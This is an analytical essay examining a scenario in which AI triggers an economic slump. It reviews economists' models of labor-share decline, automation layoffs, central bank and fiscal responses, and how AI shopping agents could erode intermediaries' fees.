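If output grows by 3% in a year and total pay grows by 1%, ghost GDP is 2 percentage points. The definition avoids the accounting objection because it doesn't require any income to disappear.

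But this definition also loses most of what made the phrase alarming. If output and labor income are in the same prices, Chen's ghost GDP is the rate at which the labor share is falling. In Citrini's series, the fall between 1974 and 2024 is about 0.3 points of ghost GDP a year. The fall over the next four years is nearly 5 points a year, about 18 times as fast. These figures are useful for comparing speeds, but they measure how a country divides its output and don't show whether that output is bought. Ghost GDP is also positive in a year when output grows by 6% and pay by 4%, which most workers would be happy with.

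Chen describes the measure as a gap between output and "consumption-weighted income", but the formula contains no consumption and leaves out dividends, interest and government benefits, which people also spend. As evidence, Chen charts a different measure, the gap between real GDP growth and real personal income growth, which has widened since 2020. Personal income includes dividends and benefits, so this gap can move differently from the one in the formula.

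To connect the falling labor share with weak demand, Chen turns to the velocity of money, which is the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for part of GDP. It equals nominal GDP divided by the money supply. Citrini's narrator says that velocity "flatlined". Chen assumes that it rises and falls with consumption as a share of output, and that consumption is

C = c × (labor income) + (1 − c) × (capital income),

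where c is the share of each dollar that workers spend. Velocity then falls whenever the labor share does, unless the government transfers money to households.

Neither assumption works well. When a company spends its profits on a data center, money changes hands just as it does when a household buys groceries, so a shift from consumption to investment needn't slow the circulation of money. The formula for consumption also requires the two groups' propensities to consume to add up to one, so if workers spend 90 cents of each dollar, owners can spend only 10. With a labor share of 56%, consumption could be at most 56% of output even if workers spent everything they earned, but in the US it is about 70%.

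As evidence, Chen notes that the velocity of M2, a measure of money that includes cash and most bank deposits, fell 36%, from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. The labor share also fell, but that can't account for much of the drop in velocity. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar, even the ten-point fall in Citrini's scenario would lower velocity by only about 15% under Chen's formula, and the official labor share has fallen far more slowly. Velocity also depends on the money supply and the interest rate on savings, neither of which depends on who earns the income.

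Chen is more careful about falling prices and calls them a genuine competing mechanism that could weaken the crisis. Lower prices would help less if households spend most of their money on things AI doesn't make much cheaper, such as housing and healthcare.

### The Engels' pause

The more modest claim, that new technology can enrich owners for a long time while wages lag behind, has a precedent in the Engels' pause, a period of the British Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who wrote about the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst at SK Ventures, raised the precedent with Robert Armstrong, a *Financial Times* columnist who had sided with the note's critics. Armstrong then argued that a more nuanced version of the scenario could hold up, according to Lichtenberg.

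In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, a drop the same size as the one in Citrini's scenario. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. In the sixty years after 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

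Yet the British economy kept growing. In Allen's model, new machines raised the demand for capital, which pushed the return on capital from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Factory owners saved much of their profit and invested it in more machines and buildings, so their spending made up for what workers could not afford to buy. This corresponds to the middle column of the table, where investment fills the gap. Wages began to keep pace once the country had built enough capital to use the new technology fully. The Engels' pause therefore supports Citrini's fears about wages much better than its prediction of a slump.

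The journalist Ryan Avent sees a similar mechanism in the AI boom. In a *Financial Times* article that he summarizes in *Alphaville and other things*, he argues that AI needs so much investment that capital could again become scarce, which would let its owners take an outsized share of the gains. Workers would lose out because of strong investment, rather than because too few people are buying, as in the final stage of Citrini's scenario.

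Historians do not agree that the pause happened as Allen described it. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the calculation with newer estimates of British GDP and found that labor's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it fell to 44.4%. The disagreement comes mostly from the prices used to adjust wages. If a mill worker's pay stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change, that pay buys no more bread than before but is worth twice as much cloth. Allen used the cost of what workers bought, while Crafts used the prices of what the country produced, which is the right basis for calculating labor's share of output.

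Crafts used the same underlying series for money wages as Allen, so the result does not depend on assuming that workers earned more. The result is still consistent with hardship, because output per worker grew 1.6 times as much as workers' purchasing power between 1770 and 1840. But productivity grew slowly in those decades, the population grew fast, and most of the increase in capital's share came at the expense of landowners. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of labor-saving technology sharply reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere".

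Allen told Armstrong by email that he thinks the United States and Britain have been in another Engels' pause since the early 1970s. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) divides the past four centuries into four phases and finds that average real wages kept pace with output in two of them. They fell behind during the Industrial Revolution, when factories replaced cottage workshops, and again after 1973, when services replaced factory work. In both periods a new economic system destroyed many established livelihoods, while the new jobs paid some people well and others badly.

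If Allen is right, the pause began half a century before AI agents. *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (The News International, September 2026) put corporate margins at a record 14.9% of GDP and the labor share at a record low. But Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI.

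American GDP has grown over those fifty years despite several recessions, so an economy can evidently adjust to a labor share that falls by a fraction of a point a year. In Citrini's scenario, the share falls ten points in only four years. Even on Allen's figures, a shift of that size took Britain more than half a century, so factory owners had decades to invest in mills and railways, and that investment replaced workers' lost spending.

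## Economic models of a slump caused by automation

Citrini's note gives dates, share prices and an unemployment rate, but never explains how its economy works. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith complained that "we can't really see what assumptions they're making". Smith took no side on which jobs and companies AI would disrupt, but doubted that the disruption would cause a recession. He could think of two vaguely plausible ways for an AI boom to crash the economy, but considered neither likely, and he added that "we know how to deal with" a crash if one came.

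Other economists have modeled such a slump, some in direct response to the note. According to Daly's *The Convergence Problem*, Mike Konczal used DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models to formalize criticisms about the distribution of income. Many central banks use these models, in which households and companies plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy. The simpler models below are easier to check by hand, and they differ mainly in what the owners of AI do with their money.

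### Owners who already have enough

Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend all their wages, while each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, those workers move to the coconut groves and output rises. Then a coconut harvester replaces the workers in the groves, who have no other jobs to move to and no wages to spend. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them, so the machines produce 200, although they could produce 10,000.

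Imas's formal model also has workers and owners. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents, and everyone has some baseline spending that doesn't depend on income. Companies produce only what people buy, and nobody invests, so

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume).

The average propensity weights each group's propensity by its share of income. Workers begin with 60% of income, so the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Baseline spending of 38 supports an output of 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. Advanced AI cuts the labor share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending, but only to 40, because people want only so much. The average propensity falls to 0.235, and output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

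Output falls whenever the shift of income towards owners reduces buying by more than low prices increase it, so the result depends heavily on how soon people run out of things they want. If low prices raise baseline spending only from 38 to 40, output falls once the labor share drops below 57%, and a ten-point fall like the one in the note lowers output by 11%. But if low prices raised baseline spending from 38 to 80, output wouldn't fall even if workers earned nothing.

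Imas doubts that they will, since earlier generations never imagined wanting air conditioning or video games. Owners may also invest what they don't spend. In a version of the model with investment, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50% to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic, and output falls to about 37. This result depends on a floor under interest rates, because without one, rates would drop until companies borrowed all the savings. Imas also expects automation to come gradually and governments to act before output shrinks. He concludes that weak demand could slow AI-driven growth but probably won't turn it negative.

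Imas also describes an older model, from *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which automation shrinks the economy because people save too little. Young people save out of their wages, and their savings pay for the country's machines. As software lasts longer, companies need fewer programmers to write new software, so wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a saving rate of 85% instead of 20%, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so the decline it describes is far too slow to produce a crash in 2027.

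### Workers, capitalists and the interest rate

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model a slump caused by a much smaller shift of income. Their economy has workers, who spend everything they earn, and capitalists, the richest 10%, who own all the machines. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Capital does 40% of production tasks at first. Advances in AI raise this to 43% over a few years, and capital's share of income rises by the same three points.

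What happens next depends on the central bank. Suppose it leaves the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, where it was. Since workers spend exactly what they earn, the capitalists' income has to equal what the capitalists themselves spend on consumption and new machines. At a given interest rate, the two match at only one level. If output was 100, that level was 40, and AI doesn't change it. But 40 is now 43% of output, so output must be

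40 ÷ 0.43 = 93.

Workers' income falls from 60 to 53, and capitalists gain nothing. Each company automated to raise its own profits, but together they reduced the wages that workers spent on their products. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity. The same formula gives an 18.5% fall in output for the note's shift in the capital share from 44% to 54%.

If the central bank instead sets the interest rate so that everyone who wants work has it, the same technology produces a boom. Companies invest heavily and output gradually rises by 10%. Workers are worse off at first because the labor share drops before companies have built the machines that raise output. They end up with 57% of 110, or about 63, which is more than they started with.

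Fornaro and Wolf's model includes investment, wages and prices, and it still produces a slump when policy doesn't respond. That makes it a better answer to Smith's complaint than Imas's model, in which the worst outcomes require owners who want to buy almost nothing more. But Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump. They chose their figures for illustration, and they point out that AI could raise demand if people came to expect faster growth. Real workers also save a little, which would soften the result.

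### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might continue layoffs even when they can foresee that the layoffs will cause a slump. Its model covers one industry with N identical companies, whose workers are also their customers. Owners spend nothing on the industry's products. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages but bears only 1/N of the industry's lost sales.

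Converted to dollars, their illustrative values are seven companies that pay each worker $100,000 and an AI system that does the same job for $30,000. Replacing a worker saves a company $70,000. The worker finds other income of $30,000 and is $70,000 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. The company that laid off the worker loses a seventh of that, or $5,000, and its rivals lose the other $30,000.

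The company therefore gains $65,000, minus the cost of fitting AI into the job. That cost starts near zero and rises by $1,000 for each 1% of its workforce that the company has already replaced. The company stops when the cost reaches $65,000, at 65% of its workforce. In general,

share of jobs automated = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k,

where s is the saving per job, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per job, and k measures how fast the cost of fitting in AI rises. With the wage as the unit, this is (0.70 − 0.35/7) ÷ 1 = 0.65. If the seven companies decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at 0.70 − 0.35, or 35%.

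More competition makes the problem worse. The table applies the formula to industries of different sizes.

| Number of companies | Jobs automated | Extra profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6,125 | $75,500 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4,594 | $63,250 |
| 7 | 65% | $1,625 | $54,500 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51,000 |

Even if the seven companies knew all this, each would still automate 65% of jobs, because that is its best choice whatever the others do. A company that held back would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would also give up its own savings. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation.

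However, output doesn't fall in the trap as it does in an ordinary recession. An AI system produces exactly as much as the worker it replaces, and the companies sell everything they make by lowering the price. At 65% automation, the seven companies take in $22,750 less per original job for the same output. The incomes in the table don't account for these lower prices, which let customers buy more with each dollar. Some of the money that leaves the industry, such as the $30,000 for each AI system, goes to suppliers who may spend it elsewhere. Counting the owners' spending makes less difference. If they spent half their profits on the industry's products, the companies would still automate 61% of jobs.

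In a harsher version, the companies end up worse off than if none had automated. Suppose fitting AI into a job costs nothing, but the AI system costs $80,000. Replacing a worker then saves a company $20,000 and costs it $5,000 in sales, so every company replaces its whole workforce. The industry loses $35,000 in sales per job, so each company ends up $15,000 per job worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is bad for all.

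The dilemma only arises when AI is slightly cheaper than people. In the note, AI does a $180,000 job for $2,400 a year. At that price, and with the same spending habits, the companies would gain from replacing everyone even after counting all the lost sales, so their owners would have no shared interest in stopping, although workers would suffer.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits at a time of mass layoffs, because that combination would be hard to explain with ordinary models of competition. The record profit margins of 2026 are the opposite of what the trap would produce, but they are weak evidence against it because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think AI has displaced too few people so far for the effect to appear.

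### Chen's three regimes

Xupeng Chen's March 2026 paper on ghost GDP also models the displacement spiral, and follows the note more closely than the others do. In its model, AI improves at a steady rate and companies adopt it gradually, while reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people, works against the spiral. A narrower study, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), replaced the paper in November.

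Chen distinguishes three regimes. If new tasks appear as fast as AI takes over old ones, the labor share holds up. If displacement is somewhat faster, the labor share declines but the process limits itself. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the decline reinforces itself and becomes explosive.

The proof relies on an eigenvalue, which here is a number that shows whether a small disturbance to the economy dies out or grows. If it is negative, the disturbance dies out. Chen gives it as

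−[d·f′ − ρ′ + βc̄],

where d·f′ is the extra displacement that faster AI progress causes, ρ′ is the extra reinstatement, and βc̄ is the strength of the feedback from lower spending. More displacement makes the bracket larger and the eigenvalue more negative, so the disturbance dies out sooner. A stronger feedback from spending has the same effect. The formula therefore implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable, which is the reverse of Chen's claim.

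With Chen's own parameter values, the eigenvalue at full adoption is roughly −0.37, because d·f′ is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, βc̄ is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, and reinstatement is close to zero. Only very strong reinstatement could make the eigenvalue positive, yet reinstatement is supposed to calm the spiral. Chen's formula also puts the threshold for the explosive regime at AI progress of about 44% a year, but the paper illustrates that regime with a scenario of 40%.

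The simulations don't depend on the proof. With AI improving by 20% a year and no government response, consumption falls by 5–12% over ten years, compared with 5% in the recession of 2007–09. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. In the typical run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14% of the runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. That 14% reflects the ranges from which Chen drew the parameters, so it isn't the probability of a real crisis.

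In the November version, Meng and Chen drop the spiral, the regimes and the proof, and ask instead how much job loss the existing data can rule out. Most studies have found no clear decline in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. But between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for about 4–6% of their working hours, and it saved them at most about 2% of their hours. Even if employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, the effect would be hard to detect.

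In the main comparison, turning all the saved time into job cuts would reduce employment by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time that people spend with AI. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.39%. In a second comparison, the corresponding figures are 0.35% and 0.45%. The employment data therefore can't yet rule out that employers have cut an hour of work for every hour AI saves, but they don't show that this has happened.

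### High unemployment in a booming economy

The most detailed model is in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from an institute belonging to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The model divides workers into cognitive occupations, such as managers and office staff, and all other occupations, such as electricians. In the model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks and makes people more productive at others. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to look for work mostly in non-cognitive occupations, which takes time.

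Korinek and colleagues compare three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and creates no new tasks for people.

| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
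|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
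| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The labor market in the extreme scenario looks much like the one in Citrini's note, where unemployment reaches 10.2% and the labor share falls to 46%. But the scenario's economy grows by 15% a year, while Citrini's is in a deep slump. This growth isn't evidence against Citrini's slump, because Korinek and colleagues leave out the effect of layoffs on demand. They state that their model can't generate a spiral in which disruption weakens spending and causes more unemployment.

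The model's results do conflict with the note's claim that displaced professionals will push down pay in other jobs. In the extreme scenario, wages outside the cognitive occupations rise by a third, because cheap cognitive work increases demand for physical work, which AI can't do, and few cognitive workers manage to switch to it. Total labor income is 0.5% higher than without AI, so workers as a whole could spend as much as before, although cognitive workers earn 31% less in total.

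Somebody would still have to buy the extra output. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 40 cents, as in the earlier examples, consumption rises from 70 to 83 while output rises from 100 to 132. Investment and other spending would have to grow from 30 to 49 to make up the difference. That growth is possible in a boom that leaves the capital stock 56% larger than it would otherwise be, but Korinek and colleagues assume it without explaining it.

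The figures also depend on how quickly pay adjusts and how quickly investors provide capital. If cognitive wages could fall freely, they would drop by 42% in the extreme scenario and unemployment would be only 3.1%. If they adjusted very slowly, they would end up slightly above their level without AI, but unemployment would reach 15.2%. If investors were slow to provide capital, the average wage would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher, and the loss of income could spread well beyond office workers.

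### What central banks and governments can do

A central bank can end a recession without bringing back the jobs that AI replaced. Citrini's narrator says that cutting interest rates can't fix the recession in its scenario because AI, not expensive credit, caused it. An AI agent will still be far cheaper than a product manager however low rates go, which is a good reason to think the product manager's job won't come back. But lower rates also make it cheaper to build a house or a factory and less rewarding to save, so total spending rises and employers need more people for the work that AI doesn't do. In Fornaro and Wolf's boom, everyone has a job even though the labor share never recovers.

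Rate cuts can restore demand without restoring anyone's old salary, so the product manager may still earn far less than before. This is why Chen's first version calls rate cuts "insufficient" but explicitly not "useless".

Keeping everyone employed could also cause inflation for a while. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, automation at first reduces the demand for workers, so real wages have to fall if nobody is to lose their job. Employers rarely cut the dollar amount they pay, so prices have to rise to bring real wages down. The central bank could then face high inflation and a weak labor market while productivity is growing fast. Kevin Warsh, then a candidate to chair the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would push inflation down by raising productivity. In the simulation, automation lowers inflation only later, once companies have built more of the new machines.

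Interest rates might also hit zero before they have fallen far enough. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the real rate starts at only 0.5%. The rate that keeps everyone employed first rises because companies are investing heavily, but once the investment boom fades, weak consumption pushes it below zero. The central bank can't cut that far, so output falls short of what the economy could produce. An actual central bank would have more room to cut, because the limit applies to the rate before adjusting for inflation. With inflation at 2%, an interest rate of zero is a real rate of −2%, so the bank could cut the real rate by 2.5 points instead of 0.5. Imas is more pessimistic and thinks lower rates won't help if owners have all they want and see little worth investing in.

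Governments can raise spending even when rate cuts no longer work. In the earlier example of an economy that produces 100, a ten-point fall in the labor share reduced consumption by 5. To offset this, the government could borrow 5 and spend it on goods and services, or borrow 5.6 and give it to workers, who would spend 90% of it. If it taxed owners to pay for the transfer, it would have to transfer 10, because each dollar of tax also reduces the owners' spending by 40 cents. For an American GDP of $28 trillion, the three amounts are $1.4 trillion, $1.6 trillion and $2.8 trillion a year.

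The government could borrow more easily than usual in such a slump, because owners would be saving more than companies wanted to invest and would need somewhere to put the money. But if the labor share stayed low, the government would have to borrow again every year. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in their extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They know of no precedent for transfers of that size in response to new technology.

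Fornaro and Wolf favor employment subsidies or cuts in labor taxes. A subsidy lowers the cost of hiring, which holds down prices, and raises the income of people who spend most of what they earn, so it helps with both inflation and weak demand. In a slump it also encourages investment, because companies expect to sell more, but at full employment it discourages investment, because the extra consumption forces the central bank to raise interest rates.

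A universal basic income would also support spending, but in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model it wouldn't change how many jobs companies automate, because a company would still save the same amount by replacing each worker.

The slowness of remedies may be a bigger problem than a lack of them. In the first version of the paper, Chen estimates that rate cuts take a few weeks to six months, and that existing unemployment benefits respond almost at once. New transfer programs take one to three years, and retraining takes three to ten. In the note, Washington is still arguing over relief just over a year after the recession begins. Congress could easily be that slow, but existing benefits and rate cuts would support demand in the meantime.

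## AI shopping agents and the companies that live on fees

Layoffs are only one way that AI hurts companies in the scenario. Citrini Research also argues that many American companies make money because people are busy, impatient or loyal by habit. People accept a bad price to avoid more clicks, and they stay with a familiar brand without checking alternatives. Citrini calls these weaknesses "friction". Software agents don't get tired or form habits, so once they do the shopping, intermediaries that charge fees on transactions between buyers and sellers are at risk.

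The change begins with a free shopping agent from Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models. Within weeks every major AI assistant has something similar. The agents run unprompted in the background on phones and laptops. By March 2027 the median American uses 400,000 tokens a day, ten times as many as at the end of 2026. A token is a word or part of one.

Chen, whose March paper also models this part of the note, writes an intermediary's margin as

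m = m₀ + γφ

where m₀ is what it earns for real work such as moving goods or money, φ is the amount of friction in the market, and γ is how much each unit of friction adds. As AI improves, φ shrinks and the margin falls towards m₀. If a travel site earns $10 on a booking and $7 of that comes from friction, agents can take away the $7 but not the other $3. Chen's rough estimates put the friction share at 60–80% for travel booking, 40–60% for card payments and 30–50% for legal services. Chen doesn't expect friction to reach zero, because licensing rules, legal liability and long contracts protect many intermediaries.

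### Subscriptions, insurance and houses

In the scenario, agents renegotiate subscriptions that have renewed for months without being used, and introductory prices that double after a trial. By the end of 2026, they can plan a whole trip better than any travel site. They also shop for new insurance every year, so insurers lose the 15–20% of premiums that Citrini says they earn from customers who renew without comparing offers.

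On $2,000 of premiums, that comes to $300–400, but customers as a whole might save less. Insurers can offer newcomers low prices partly because they expect to charge them more later if they stay. If everybody switched every year, insurers would have little reason to make such offers, and people who already switch often would pay more.

Citrini makes a bolder claim about American home sales, which have long carried commissions of 5–6%, shared between the seller's agent and the buyer's. In the scenario, AI agents gain access to property listings and decades of sales data, and the typical buyer's agent commission in large cities falls from 2.5–3% to under 1%. On a $500,000 house, the commission would drop from at least $12,500 to less than $5,000.

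John Loeber, in *Contra Citrini7*, thinks the real-estate example shows the opposite of what Citrini intended. People have predicted the end of the real-estate broker for 20 years, and websites such as Zillow and Redfin already do much of what the job once required. Yet when Loeber and his wife bought a house, they had to use an agent, who made about $50,000 for some ten hours of work that Loeber could have done himself. He had also built and sold a company that moved insurance brokers onto software, which taught him that change always takes longer than people expect. Westenberg's *Everything is (going to be) awesome* reports that Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a similar point about online listings. Buyers may not even want a faster purchase. DelPrete (2023) cites research on the "labor illusion", in which people value a service more, up to a point, when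 it takes time.

Still, a fee of $5,000 an hour gives competitors a lot of room to charge less once the rules allow it. Loeber accepts that AI may finally put real-estate brokers out of business, so he disagrees with Citrini mostly about how soon. The housing market might even work better afterwards. In a model by Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2019), lower commissions discourage people from becoming agents. Houses then sell more easily because fewer of the agents are inexperienced, and inexperienced agents are worse at selling them.

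### DoorDash and its imagined competitors

The note's main example is the food-delivery company DoorDash. In the scenario, AI coding tools let a competent developer launch a rival app within weeks. Dozens do, and their apps pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to the driver. Drivers track jobs from twenty or thirty apps on one screen, while customers' AI agents check every app for the lowest fee and the fastest delivery. DoorDash's margins shrink to almost nothing.

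Noah Smith objected on Noahpinion that DoorDash was easy to copy even before AI, and that its profits come from having been early and from a network effect. Customers attract drivers and restaurants, and the restaurants attract more customers. Citrini's partial answer is that a new app doesn't need its own user base if every driver and every customer's agent can see every app.

But somebody still has to organize the deliveries. A company that handles most of the orders in a neighborhood can give one driver two meals for the same street, while two small apps may send two drivers. Dan Hockenmaier, whose criticism appears in Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, lists routing, trust and legal compliance among the things harder to build than an app. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, also expects the company's advantage to come from handling the whole job from order to delivery,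 according to Restaurant Business' *Why DoorDash isn't afraid of AI shopping agents*.

In his reply on Stratechery, Thompson accuses Citrini of lacking "an appreciation for dynamism and markets". He complains that Citrini treats DoorDash as a company that preys on weak-willed people. He argues that DoorDash created a new market and that customers, restaurants and drivers all choose to use it. Betteridge (2026) quotes this passage about DoorDash in *The fundamental error that doesn't exist* and answers that a company can be useful at first and exploit its position later. His example is Uber, which undercut local taxi firms by selling rides below cost and then raised its prices.

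Neither argument establishes whether agents would reduce DoorDash's profits, which depends on how much of its income comes from deliveries and how much from being the app that people open first. Nilay Patel of the technology website The Verge, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Solving the "DoorDash Problem"*, has described how agents could threaten the second kind of income without any cloned apps. If an agent orders a sandwich, the customer never sees DoorDash's advertisements, loyalty offers or suggestions for extras. DoorDash still delivers the food but loses the income it makes from people who visit its app.

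### One purchase, by card and by stablecoin

In the scenario, once the agents have compared all the prices, they try to avoid the 2–3% that merchants pay in card fees. Most switch to stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Users send them over a blockchain, a shared electronic ledger, without going through a bank. Citrini supposes that each transfer is almost instant and costs a fraction of a cent.

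Suppose a shopper buys a $100 coat with a card and the fee is 2.5%, so the merchant receives $97.50. Most of the $2.50 goes to the bank that issued the card. A much smaller part, ignored here, goes to a network such as Visa or Mastercard, which connects that bank with the merchant's. By Chen's figures, the bank spends about $1 on the shopper's cashback and about $0.30 on fraud protection. That leaves about $1.20 for profit and other costs, such as lending the shopper $100 until the bill is due.

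In a stablecoin payment, the shopper converts dollars into tokens, the agent sends them to the merchant, and the merchant converts them back into dollars. Chen puts the cost of conversion at 0.5–1.5%. The table assumes the merchant pays 1%.

| Who gets the $100 | Card | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | $97.50 | $99.00 |
| Shopper, as cashback | $1.00 | – |
| Bank, to cover fraud | $0.30 | – |
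| Bank, for other costs and profit | $1.20 | – |
| Companies that convert the money | – | $1.00 |

The merchant gains $1.50 and the shopper loses $1.00. One of them must also cover fraud losses, so together they are only about 20 cents better off. If conversion costs 1.5%, they are 30 cents worse off. The shopper also gives up a few weeks of credit and the chance to reverse the payment if the coat never arrives.

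An agent acting in the shopper's interest would therefore normally pay by card, because the coat costs the same either way and the card returns a dollar. To make the stablecoin cheaper for the shopper, the merchant would have to give up more than $1.00 of its $1.50 gain as a discount. Citrini's argument is stronger for payments between agents, whose owners might keep their money in stablecoins and avoid conversion. The two sides would then gain $1.20 together.

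Stablecoin payments are also small compared with card payments. Chen estimates them at $390 billion in 2025, less than 4% of the more than $10 trillion paid by card worldwide. Even in the note's scenario, Mastercard's revenue grows by 6% in the first quarter of 2027, although growth in purchases slows from 5.9% to 3.4%. Banks that depend on card fees are more exposed, and American Express suffers most because it also loses white-collar customers.

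### Where the lost fees go

When an intermediary loses a fee, a customer or a merchant keeps the money. Suppose that intermediaries lose $100 billion a year, and that workers and customers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar while owners spend 40 cents, as in the earlier examples. If the fees were all profit and the savings go to customers, owners spend $40 billion less and customers spend $90 billion more, so consumption rises by $50 billion. If the fees paid the wages of real-estate agents, the agents spend $90 billion less and home buyers spend $90 billion more, so consumption doesn't change. Consumption falls by $50 billion only if the fees paid wages and the savings become someone else's profit.

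Lower intermediary fees are therefore more likely to support spending than to reduce it, at least where merchants compete on price. Citrini acknowledges a similar benefit for delivery drivers, who keep more of each fee in the scenario until self-driving vehicles replace them. An investor could reasonably sell Mastercard shares for fear of lower fees without expecting a recession. Lower fees add to the slump mainly through timing and debt. People who lose their jobs cut back at once, while the savings reach millions of customers a few dollars at a time, and companies that borrowed against their fees may be unable to repay.

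The companies that run the agents may also keep some of the savings. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, is free to use and that Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, shows that Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November, and that Muse, Grok and ChatGPT together placed 90%. If a few companies control the agents, those companies could become intermediaries that charge their own fees.

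### How much agents bought by the end of 2026

Agents still made only a tiny share of purchases in late 2026. Landymore, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is $1 for every $2,000 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. Stripe's figure leaves out agents that paid through other companies, but other measures also point to a small share. Target's chief executive told analysts in November that agents accounted for only a small amount of its sales, and the consulting firm Bain found that AI assistants supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.

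Shopping by AI agents grew very fast, though estimates vary widely. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the long weekend as in the 2025 peak season, but it counts only orders that an agent completes itself, and there were hardly any of those in 2025. Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, reported that agents sold 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday but gave no dollar figure (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). On Stripe, agents spent 95% more on Black Friday than a week earlier, and a third of the people using them were first-time users (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*). Ordinary shopping also jumps on Black Friday, so that rise partly reflects the date.

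Agent orders on Forter's network grew 16-fold between early September and late November. At that pace, a share of 0.05% would reach 5% in about five months, close to Citrini's timetable. But this growth is a poor guide to the next five months, because it covers the first three months after Meta launched Muse in September and runs into the holidays.

The agents also made many mistakes. In a test described by Wahba, Visa sent 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. In a survey, 54% of adults had used AI for some part of their shopping, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction.

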